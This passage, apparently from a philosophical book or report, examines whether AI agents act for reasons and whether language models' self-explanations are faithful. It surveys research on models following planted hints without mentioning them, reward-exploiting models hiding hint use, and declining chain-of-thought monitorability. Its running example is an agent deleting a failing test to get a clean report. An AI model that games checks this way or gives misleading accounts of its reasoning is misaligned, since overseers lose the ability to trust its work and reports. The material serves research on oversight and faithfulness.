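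These views can lead to different conclusions about the deleted test. Suppose we can predict what the agent does in hundreds of tasks by assuming it wants clean reports. On a shallow theory, the agent does want them, and this explains why it deleted the test. On a deep theory, that explanation could still be false, because the agent may have no internal representation of a clean report as a goal.

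### A goal or a habit?

Whichever theory we prefer, we need to rule out the simpler explanation that training rewarded the agent whenever a failing test disappeared, and left it with a habit of deleting failing tests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a similar case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that points to a learned response.

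We can do something similar with the agent by changing its situation and running it again.

| What we change | If it wants a clean report | If it wants working code but thinks the test is wrong | If it has a habit of deleting failing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| We tell it that the test is right | Deletes the test | Fixes the code | Deletes the test |
| We count missing tests as failures | Tries something else | Tries something else | Deletes the test |

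One participant in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, says a system wants something if it keeps turning back towards that thing whatever obstacles it meets. The same idea applies to the climber, whose hands would have adjusted to a stuck rope if he had meant to let go.

The results would be evidence rather than proof, because the agent could have a more complicated habit than the one in the table, or it could have a goal but fail to detect that the rules had changed.

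### The case for taking wants literally

Philosophers who take a shallow view often state it as a general rule, called *interpretationism*. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. They stress that the rule doesn't require consciousness or intelligence, and that very simple creatures may satisfy it. If the agent's behaviour matches the table's predictions for a system that wants a clean report, and keeps doing so in other tasks, an interpretationist can say that the agent literally wanted one.

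Frankish also takes a shallow view and credits chatbots with millions of beliefs, but he allows them only one basic desire, which is to play what he calls the chat game. Playing it means producing responses that would count as cooperative in a human conversation. A chess computer similarly wants to play chess, though not for enjoyment. His reason is that taking the intentional stance means ascribing the desires a system ought to have given its needs, and a language model has no needs. It doesn't have to stay alive or cooperate with others, so it gains nothing by informing or warning anyone.

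Frankish's argument seems weaker for a coding agent than for a chatbot. He says the chat game might also explain people's linguistic behaviour if we looked only at that. We ascribe more desires to people because of everything else they do. But a coding agent also does other things, such as running programs and deleting files. A desire to be a cooperative conversational partner doesn't predict that it will delete a test instead of fixing the code. Frankish could reply that the agent is playing a coding game, but its goals within the game would still explain the deletion. Also, not everyone ties desires to needs. List defines a desire as a representation of a state to achieve, or a ranking of such states, and a system can have either without needing anything.

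Many deep theories also allow for desires in machines. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers language agents, which are systems that use a language model to plan and act, and that keep records in ordinary language. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are sentence-like states in a language of thought. *AI Wellbeing* argues that language agents have such states, with English as their language of thought. Psychofunctionalists may still object, because they hold that beliefs must work the way psychology finds human beliefs work, and language agents are very different from us internally.

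### Looking for goals inside the network

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes looking for beliefs and desires in a system's internal workings. Chalmers calls the project *propositional interpretability* because philosophers regard belief and desire as attitudes to propositions. For example, someone can believe that a test will fail, want it to fail, or assign a *credence* (subjective probability) of 0.3 to its failing. Chalmers argues that we need to know the attitude as well as the topic. An AI system that believes members of some group are often denied loans is very different from one that has this as a goal.

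The long-term aim is *thought logging*, a running record of a system's most important attitudes. Chalmers gives an example from chess. A similar log for the coding agent might read:

- Goal: the report shows no failures.
- Judgement (credence 0.9): if I delete the test, the report will show no failures.
- Goal: I delete the test.
- Action: I delete the test.

Chalmers also describes *reason logging*, which would record which attitudes led to which. Davidson's example of Larry, who had two reasons to visit the barber but acted on only one, shows why these links matter. Without them, a log might list several goals that would make sense of the deletion but not show which one led to it.

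The project has a forerunner in philosophy. In 1974 David Lewis imagined that we knew all the physical facts about a man called Karl and had to work out what he believed and wanted. A year earlier, Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem using only facts about behaviour. We will never know everything about Karl's brain, but engineers can inspect every weight and activation in a network. They still lack a complete theory of how to work out a network's beliefs and desires from those numbers.

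Existing theories of representation rely mainly on two ideas. One is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. If a pattern of activations appears whenever a test fails, it may represent the failure. The other is that what a state represents depends on how the system uses it. If strengthening the pattern makes the agent start repairing code, that also suggests the pattern represents a failure. Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither idea is enough by itself.

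There are practical obstacles too. Researchers have had more success finding concepts than whole propositions. If the concepts *delete* and *test* are both active, the agent might be representing "delete the test" or "don't delete the test". Researchers also use probes, small classifiers that read a particular piece of information from the activations, but a probe finds only what someone thought to look for. To train one, they need examples with known answers, which are easier to get for facts about a board game than for a model's goals.

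What a state is about may also depend on the agent's environment. Two identical agents in different banks may both aim to delete "the failing test", but they are aiming at different tests. Chalmers suggests either giving the interpreter facts about the environment or settling for descriptions that don't depend on those facts.

Chalmers defines *generalised* attitudes, which don't require a mind, in response to the objection that a program can't believe or want anything because it has no mind. Even a thermostat has a goal in this sense. Researchers can therefore study an AI system's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. But if they found such a goal, we would still have to decide whether it amounted to wanting something in the ordinary sense.

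Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that looking inside the system can't settle the matter without studying behaviour in many different settings. For example, they distinguish believing something from *accepting* it, which means treating it as settled for some practical purpose. A lawyer preparing a defence may accept that her client is innocent without believing it. The agent might likewise accept that the test is obsolete in order to finish the job. Acceptance can guide behaviour much as belief does, so a probe may not tell them apart. Friedman and Duede would vary the evidence and the practical stakes, since a belief should respond to evidence but not to stakes. For instance, we could tell the agent that its code will decide real loans. If it then stops treating the test as obsolete, it had probably accepted that the test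 was obsolete without believing it.

That seems a good reason to combine the two approaches, and Friedman and Duede don't reject work on models' internals. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act.

### Playing a part

Language models can adopt many roles, so another doubt is whether an apparent goal belongs to the model or only to the role it is playing. An actor whose character locks up dissidents may have no wish to lock up anyone. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) uses this comparison to criticise research that credits AI systems with scheming. Similarly, the model behind the coding agent may only be playing a careless programmer.

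In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested how much playing a role affects a model's internal representation of truth. They had models play historical figures such as Darwin, and trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. They applied the probes to falsehoods that the character would have believed, such as the claim that light travels through a luminiferous aether. They scaled the scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1.

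After training on answers written in character, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B gave the character's identity in 98% of its answers. But the falsehoods moved up the scale by only 0.05, and the model defended them only 14% of the time when challenged. More thorough character training moved them up by 0.12, and the model then defended them 62% of the time. In models that training had made broadly malicious, falsehoods such as denials of historical atrocities moved up by 0.28.

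So a model can play a part without much change in what it represents as true, though some training changes this more. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may measure something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. They also tested beliefs about the world rather than goals, so the results don't show whether a model takes on a character's goals just as superficially.

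The best reply to the objection is that a character's goals can explain what happens. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) argues that a language model sometimes infers the beliefs and desires of whoever wrote the text so far, and that these inferred states then cause what it writes next. If a character's goal, inferred in this way, caused the agent to delete the test, then that goal is part of the explanation. Unlike an actor who pretends to steal, the agent really did delete the test.

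We can also describe the player separately from the character. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) gives the example of Roberta, who plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. The Queen has her own beliefs and desires within the story, while Roberta wants to keep up the pretence and enjoy the game. An explanation that cites the character's goal holds only while the model is playing that character. "It wanted a clean report" may be true of the agent during this task but of little use for predicting what the same model will do in another role.

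### Changing goals and changing agents

A model's apparent goals may also change with the wording of its instructions. Some changes are reasonable, just as a loan officer behaves differently if her manager tells her to take fewer risks. But if "make the tests pass" led a coding agent to delete a failing test and the equivalent "get the tests to pass" led it to fix the code, it would be hard to say the agent had a settled goal in either case.

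Chalmers replies that unreliable answers don't show that a model has no beliefs at all. Models answer many questions consistently. Where their answers vary with the prompt, they may be making different judgements at different times, or be in a state like what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing" in people. An agent's goals may also be consistent in some cases and vary with the prompt in others, which we can check by rewording its instructions and seeing what it does.

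It can also be unclear which entity would be acting for reasons. The candidates Frankish mentions include the abstract model, a particular copy running on a server and the short-lived activity of one chat session. List argues that agency belongs to the AI system as a whole and not to the computer that runs it, just as a person makes a choice and her brain doesn't. In our case, the best candidate is probably the whole running agent, including its instructions, its tools and the files it has read. The agent may exist for only ten minutes, but Davidson allowed that a passing whim can be part of a reason, so existing briefly doesn't seem to rule out having a reason.

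### The agent and its parts

Suppose an AI agent deletes a test, and an engineer records every activation that led to the deletion. She could use the record to show how the agent arrived at its output, but she might not learn from it what the agent's reason was. A reason is a consideration that favours an action, and an activation of 0.62 doesn't favour anything. Chalmers similarly argues that an account of a system's algorithm may predict what the system does without explaining why.

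*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the *vehicle* of a representation, such as a pattern of activations, from its *content*, which is what the pattern stands for. We need the content to make sense of the behaviour. The paper also argues that we can't identify a part's role without looking at what it contributes to the whole. Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience, in which someone who studied an ostrich feather by itself would never learn that birds can fly.

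List has a further argument, that the whole agent's goal may be a better candidate for the cause than the exact state of its parts. He counts a mental state as the difference-making cause of an action only if two things are true:

1. Without that state, the agent would not have performed the action.
2. With that state, the agent would also have performed the action in other similar circumstances.

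If the agent wanted a clean report, its goal could meet both conditions. The exact pattern of activations probably fails the first, because a slightly different pattern would have led to the same deletion. Similarly, when someone raises her arm to vote, her intention explains the movement better than the exact state of her neurons does, since she would have raised her arm even if a few neurons had fired differently.

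The parts still matter because they implement the goal, if there is one, and because details about them can undermine an explanation that cites a reason. If the engineer finds that the word "failed" triggers a deletion whatever else is in the file, the agent probably has a habit rather than a goal.

### Which views allow a reason?

Whether the agent deleted the test for a reason depends partly on facts about the agent and partly on what we take beliefs and desires to be.

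| View of belief and desire | Could "it wanted a clean report" be literally true? |
|---|---|
| The intentional stance is only a useful way of speaking | Its usefulness gives us no grounds to think so |
| Interpretationism | Yes, if the goal explains the agent's behaviour well |
| List's realism | Yes, and the success of the explanation is evidence for it |
| Deep theories that require internal representations | Yes, if the right internal states exist and caused the deletion |
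| Psychofunctionalism | Only if the agent's states work enough like human ones |
| Desires require needs or consciousness | Not if the agent lacks them |

Interpretationism and List's realism make it fairly easy for an AI system to act for a reason, but an agent that deletes tests out of habit doesn't do so on either view. On Davidson's account, the agent's attitude and belief must also have caused the deletion in the right way, and evidence from inside the network could help show whether they did.

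Even if the agent had a reason, it may not be able to tell us about it as a person can. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that language models can't plausibly have the intentions that would give their words literal meaning. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' words are meaningful but that chatbots lack communicative intentions. Either view of language could be right even if the agent did delete the test for a reason. If the agent then writes "I deleted the test because it was obsolete", we can still ask whether that sentence is true.

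## Do a language model's stated reasons match what produced its answer?

Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test and writes "I deleted the test because it was obsolete". If the test was obsolete, the agent has named a normative reason for deleting it. The agent's statement alone doesn't show whether this was also the operative reason. To check, we can run the agent again on a copy of the project in which the documentation describes the test as current. If the agent still deletes the test and gives some other justification, its first explanation was probably wrong.

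A statement like the agent's is a *self-explanation*, a model's own account of why it gave an answer or took an action. A model can write one after answering, and people often read its chain of thought as one too. Researchers have tested both kinds by changing a model's input and comparing its explanations with its behaviour.

### Planting a cue

The best-known test uses multiple-choice questions. Researchers first ask a question without a hint, and the model picks, say, option C. They then repeat the question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint made the difference by Woodward's criterion. The researchers then check whether the model's explanation mentions the professor.

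The test resembles Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment, except that researchers can identify which answers a hint changed, not just its average effect.

Miles Turpin and colleagues used this method on language models in 2023. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes how Turpin's team biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, for instance by putting the right answer in the same position in every example that came before a question. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models wrote detailed reasoning in support of their wrong answers and never mentioned the position. We would call this confabulation in a person, and the models' outputs show the same pattern, whatever we think about their sincerity.

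Those models reasoned step by step only when a prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained *reasoning models*, which write long chains of thought without being asked. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two of these with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that, in these tests, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so the omissions weren't simply due to a lack of space. Chen and colleagues also found that a model rewarded in training for exploiting hints used them more but acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

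Young tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 exam questions with and without hints, and the hints changed the answer to the suggested option in 10,276 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning showed the answer's dependence on the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models did not reliably have higher rates.

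| What the hint tells the model | Cases in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this option | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 79.4% |

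The sixth hint had no text. Young moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, which rarely changed the models' answers. Among the written hints, models most often acknowledged those that look like cheating and least often acknowledged those that apply social pressure, so reading the chain of thought is a poor way to find out whether a model is merely agreeing with someone.

These rates depend heavily on how researchers word the hints and what they count. A second method of scoring Young's results, which started with a search for words such as "professor", gave 82.6% overall. It gave 97.3% for the professor hint, presumably because a model can mention the professor without indicating that his opinion determined its answer. For DeepSeek-R1, Chen and colleagues found 39% and Young found 74.8%, while Barez and colleagues cite a third study that found 59%. Young's hints were more explicit than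 Chen's, which probably explains some of the difference. We should therefore be wary of treating any of these figures as a model's overall faithfulness.

Which text people see also matters. Young used a rough keyword count and found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. An applicant who receives only the final answer from such a model would learn nothing about the hint, even though the bank could find it in the reasoning.

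### Hints that made no difference

Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports that models mentioned a hint in 20.7% of the main trials under ordinary instructions, a much lower figure. Mehta ran 9,154 trials in December 2025 on 11 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4. GPT-5.2 mentioned 2.0% of its hints and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned 48.5%. A Qwen model had the highest rate, 57.1%, but in only 57 trials.

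However, the 20.7% includes every question that contained a hint, even if the hint had no effect. In one trial, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag. The omission seems fine, since the tag didn't change the answer. Models chose the hinted option in 1,281 of the main trials and mentioned the hint in 899 of those, or 70%. The 70% isn't a fair estimate of ordinary behaviour either, because it includes trials in which Mehta told the models to look for hints and report them.

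Models given that instruction mentioned every hint in the main experiment. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hints, models still reported hints 68.2% of the time. In a further experiment, the instruction raised the share of answers that followed the misleading hint from 29.5% to 53.2%. Telling models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made almost no difference.

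Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints. In the trials with ordinary instructions, they answered yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they had deliberately left the hints out, but this doesn't follow, because the hint was still in the conversation when the models were asked about it. A model could find it then, whether or not it had influenced the first answer. The false reports also suggest that models tend to answer yes when asked about hints.

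### Cues in emails and files

A bank's agent would be more likely to find a cue in an email or a customer's file than in a remark about a professor. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of case with 15 open-weight models, including the recent DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Inkling. In one scenario, a user asks about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, that the model has to infer them from. It appears either in the user's message or in a tool's output.

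Gema and colleagues required the reasoning to record a decision to fit the answer to the user's views, which is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue. All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came through a tool than when the same words were in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also did so less often when they had to infer the user's views. Some answers may have matched those views by chance, though the researchers counted only questions on which the model had taken no firm position without the cue.

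For the newest closed models, most of the evidence comes from their developers. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning can be used to monitor it. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's earlier models, although its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models.

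Being easy to monitor and being faithful are different but connected properties of a model's reasoning text. The more a model can work out without writing it down, the more that text can leave out. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measures, one of them a set of faithfulness scores. None of the three companies reports all five, and outsiders can't easily repeat the tests the companies do report.

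### Can an observer predict the model's next answer?

Checking whether an explanation left out one planted cue doesn't tell us how useful the rest of it is. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on the idea that reading a faithful explanation should make someone better at predicting the model's answers to similar cases. In the same way, an applicant who is told that a bank refused him because of his missed payments should be better able to predict what it would do if his payment record were different.

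In one version, a model reads a description of a patient, predicts whether he has heart disease and explains its answer. The researchers then pick a second patient from the same medical data who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. A different model, the predictor, sees both descriptions and the first answer, and predicts what the original model will say about the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

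Mayne and colleagues compare the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions using a measure they call *normalized simulatability gain*, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20.

NSG = (0.86 − 0.80) ÷ (1 − 0.80) = 0.06 ÷ 0.20 = 0.30

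So the explanations eliminated 30% of the predictor's errors. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 56% instead, the NSG would have been only 0.06 ÷ 0.50 = 0.12, because the predictor would have started with more errors. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

The researchers tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most concerned health, income, employment or bank marketing, and some were moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped when results were averaged over five predictors, with gains of 11% to 37%. The results were similar when predictors read chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. Among the Qwen models, larger ones gave more useful explanations, but size made no clear difference among the closed models.

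Part of the remaining error would exist even with perfect explanations, because language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions. For Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach only 77.8%, while the model's explanations achieved 35.6%. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, object more generally to tests that alter the input, since even removing a comma can change a model's answer. This matters less for tests that plant a cue and count only changes to the hinted option, because random changes would also lead to the other options.

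Some explanations were misleading. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. The rate was about 15% for the smallest Qwen model and 7.7% for GPT-5.2.

One of GPT-5.2's failures came from a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders. Under its stated principle, GPT-5.2 should have continued again, but it chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. The average gain from explanations was 6.0% across the moral dilemmas, compared with 42.8% on predicting diabetes.

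### Does it help that the model is explaining itself?

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one written by another model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson similarly compared people who made a judgement with observers who guessed what had influenced it.

| Family | Gain from the model's own explanations | Gain from another model's explanations |
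|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations were better than another model's explanations in every model family, even when the other model was stronger overall. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access, although it is unclear whether the advantage comes from anything like self-observation. The advantage is also small. Another model that knew only the question and the answer could give an explanation with roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. People had a much larger advantage over their observers in Morris and colleagues' experiments on choosing homes and films, though the two studies measured different things.

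### Passing one test and failing the other

The lending rule shows how the same kind of explanation can do badly when researchers plant cues and fairly well when they ask for predictions.

Suppose a bank's language model nearly always follows the formula from the beginning, but refuses some borderline applicants because of their religion. Its explanations give the formula and never mention religion. A predictor guesses the model's decisions on 100 further applications, and gets 80 right without the explanation and 96 right with it. The four it still gets wrong are applicants whose religion changed the decision. The NSG is 0.16 ÷ 0.20 = 0.80, which would be far better than anything Mayne and colleagues found. A cue-planting test would give the same explanations a score of zero, because it counts only the decisions that religion changed, and the explanations mention religion in none of them.

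Both results are correct, because the explanation conveys most of the decision rule but leaves out one factor that matters a great deal to four people. Conversely, the explanation "I considered the whole file, including the applicant's religion" would pass a simple check for mentioning religion but would help little in predicting anything.

Someone who wants to know how a model will treat most of the next thousand applications should care more about how well its explanations predict its decisions. Someone who suspects discrimination should test the model with planted cues, because an average can hide discrimination. In a task about predicting income, Mayne and colleagues found that misleading explanations were no more common when the two people being compared differed in sex, race or age. They were more common when the people differed in education or occupation. This is mildly reassuring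 for that task, but it doesn't hold everywhere. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, models rarely mentioned religion when it had changed a decision.

### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought explains an answer only if its steps are sound, affected the answer, and disclose the relevant causes. They found that about a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret models, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI.

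Barez and colleagues also give examples that don't involve planted cues. In one, a model wrongly calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in a later step without comment. Following the written steps would give a different answer, so something else must have produced the correct one. In another, a model adds two numbers, then describes a method it had not used. Barez and colleagues suspect this happens partly because these networks run many operations in parallel. A text has to present one step after another, so it can describe only some of the routes to an answer.

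They also cite a case in which researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144. The model still answered 12, which Barez and colleagues take to show that it had not relied on the step. This is weaker evidence because, as in the experiment with James's sprints, the model may have used the step when it was there.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply that critics mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Any readable account of a network's computation has to leave some things out, possibly including a planted hint. They repeated the usual test on several open models and, like earlier researchers, found that most chains of thought did not mention the hint. They then examined those cases in other ways.

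First, researchers replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of the supposed failures in many settings, and in as many as 72% in one. Second, they made the model unlearn individual reasoning steps, and found that for some models more than half of the supposed failures contained a step that had contributed to the answer.

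They also separated two routes by which a hint could affect the answer. It could do so directly, or it could change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *x* be the question without a hint, *c* the reasoning the model writes for it, and *c*ₕ the reasoning it writes when the hint is present. If *p* is the probability the model gives to the hinted answer, the indirect effect is the average of

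*p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

In both terms the model sees the question without the hint, and only the reasoning differs. For example, if swapping in *c*ₕ raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the reasoning has raised it by 0.30. Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in most settings, even when *c*ₕ never mentioned the hint. So in those settings the chain of thought affected the answer and wasn't merely added after the model had settled on one.

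Finally, they had models write many chains of thought for each question and estimated how often at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For a small Gemma model and the professor hint, the figure was close to 90%. For two small Llama models it stayed below 50%, and for less conspicuous hints extra attempts barely helped the small models. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many failures are cases of incompleteness. But someone who reads only one explanation doesn't benefit from the 15 others the model might have written. Zaman and Srivastava's automatic judge was also poor at recognising mentions of a hint, although the results of their first two methods held up when they kept only texts with no hint-related words.

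The indirect effect shows that the reasoning helped produce the answer, but not that it accurately explains why the model gave that answer. Some chains of thought that omit a hint may be like the tired loan officer's explanation, which correctly gives the missed payments as her reason but leaves out why they seemed decisive.

Other stated reasons are false. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem to which researchers had added the hint "the answer is 4". The model calculated 0.8, rewrote it as 4/5 and then gave the answer as 4, which doesn't follow mathematically. It is therefore useful to check whether the stated reasons would have led to the same answer without the hint. If they would, the explanation may only be incomplete, but if they wouldn't, it is misleading about what determined the answer.

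The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues don't require a chain of thought to match every internal step, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. Both recommend checking with causal tests. They disagree mainly about how much it proves when a chain of thought doesn't mention a hint, and on that point Zaman and Srivastava seem right. But their argument does little to reassure an applicant who wants to know whether his religion counted against him, because that is the very factor the chain of thought may have left out.

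Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments that people can assess for themselves. A doctor can check whether the evidence a model cites supports a diagnosis, whatever led the model to it. In the terms used earlier, the model would be supplying normative reasons. Herrewijnen and colleagues still say it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful explanation. A loan applicant who relied on one could spend a year repairing his payment record when his payments had not been the problem.

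### A button that does nothing

Researchers can also change something that makes no difference to a task and see whether a model's report changes anyway. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) did this with reports about a model's current state rather than its reasons. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, giving a new reason each time. Whenever they used a tool, they also had to rate their state from 1, "at ease", to 7, "maximum distress".

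One of the tools was described as resetting the model's internal processing to a neutral state and was recommended for "elevated processing strain". It only returned a message that the reset was complete. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points, although the task was still impossible. The drop was 0.38 for GPT-5.1, whose ratings were already low, and 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool that only checked the system's status had a smaller effect on all four models.

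Further trials showed that the tool's description was mainly responsible. Szeider also told the models to base their ratings only on whether submissions were succeeding and to treat language about strain as cosmetic. These instructions did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

Szeider calls this a failure of *semantic invariance*, meaning that the reports changed with the wording of the situation even though the state of the task had not changed. The reports could still have been true, because the description might have altered some internal state that the ratings correctly tracked, just as a sugar pill can make a person feel better. But the ratings were clearly no guide to whether the models were making progress. If a bank asked its agent how a difficult case was going, renaming a button could be enough to make the answer more positive.

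### Training models to mention what mattered

Researchers can measure whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour, so they can also reward a model for explanations that match. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this with GPT-OSS-120B and models from the Qwen3 family. The model answers a question that contains a cue. A second model reads the reasoning and predicts what the first would have answered without the cue. Training favours reasoning that leads to a correct prediction. When the reasoning leads to a wrong one, the first model rewrites the reasoning to state the cue's influence, and the rewrites become training examples.

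The training discourages models from leaving cues out of their reasoning, but not from following them. In one example, a wife asks whether it was wrong to eat the doughnut her husband was saving, and adds that she thinks the answer is no. GPT-OSS-120B answered yes without that remark and no with it. Before training, its reasoning called the act minor and didn't mention her opinion as an influence. After training, the model explained why eating the doughnut was inconsiderate, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no.

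On a set of logic problems, the monitor went from identifying 12% of influenced answers from the reasoning to identifying 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Across the tests with cues, a combined score for catching real influences and avoiding false alarms rose by about 35 points. Asking models to reason more faithfully helped much less.

When the two questions differed in a more ordinary way, such as asking about different objects, predictions improved by only about 2 points. In some cases, the improvement came from the model answering more consistently rather than reasoning more clearly. Training on one kind of change didn't carry over to the other. Models also remained poor at acknowledging cues against an option, such as a label marking it as incorrect. So the training taught them to report certain kinds of influence, including some cues they hadn't seen before, but not influences in general.

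*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses two smaller models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Suppose a model is told that Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and is asked why. It answers that Jordan wanted to be helpful. The researchers then add a word, so that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, and the model now answers that Jordan wanted to take the credit. Its explanation should mention "secretly" because the word changed the answer. If the word hadn't changed the answer, the explanation should leave it out.

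| | Explanation mentions the word | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| The word changed the answer | Reward | No reward |
| The word changed nothing | No reward | Reward |

Without the second row, a model could earn rewards by mentioning everything, much as Mehta's models did when told to look for hints. Cheah and colleagues measured the correlation between whether an inserted word had mattered and whether the explanation mentioned it. After training on inserted words, the correlation rose from close to zero to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen. The models also improved on kinds of question they hadn't trained on.

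The researchers also trained versions of the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. These versions became fairly good at detecting the word's influence, but still failed to mention the word when they explained an answer.

Like Hase and Potts, Cheah and colleagues found that the skill generalised little. After training on inserted words, Llama became slightly better at disclosing the influence of a user's opinion, with a correlation of 0.18, but Qwen did not. The researchers also determined which words mattered before training and didn't update these labels as the models changed, so some of the main improvement may have come from the models' decisions shifting to fit the old labels rather than from their explanations becoming more accurate.

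## Can a language model observe its own internal states?

Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan applicant and explains that his missed payments counted most, and tests confirm that they did. The model could have produced this correct explanation from training text about lending, without any access to its own workings, because nearly all lenders care about missed payments.

A guess based on how most lenders decide is right only as long as the model decides the same way. If further training led the model to give more weight to the applicant's postcode, a report that depended on its internal state would change too, but a guess would still cite the missed payments.

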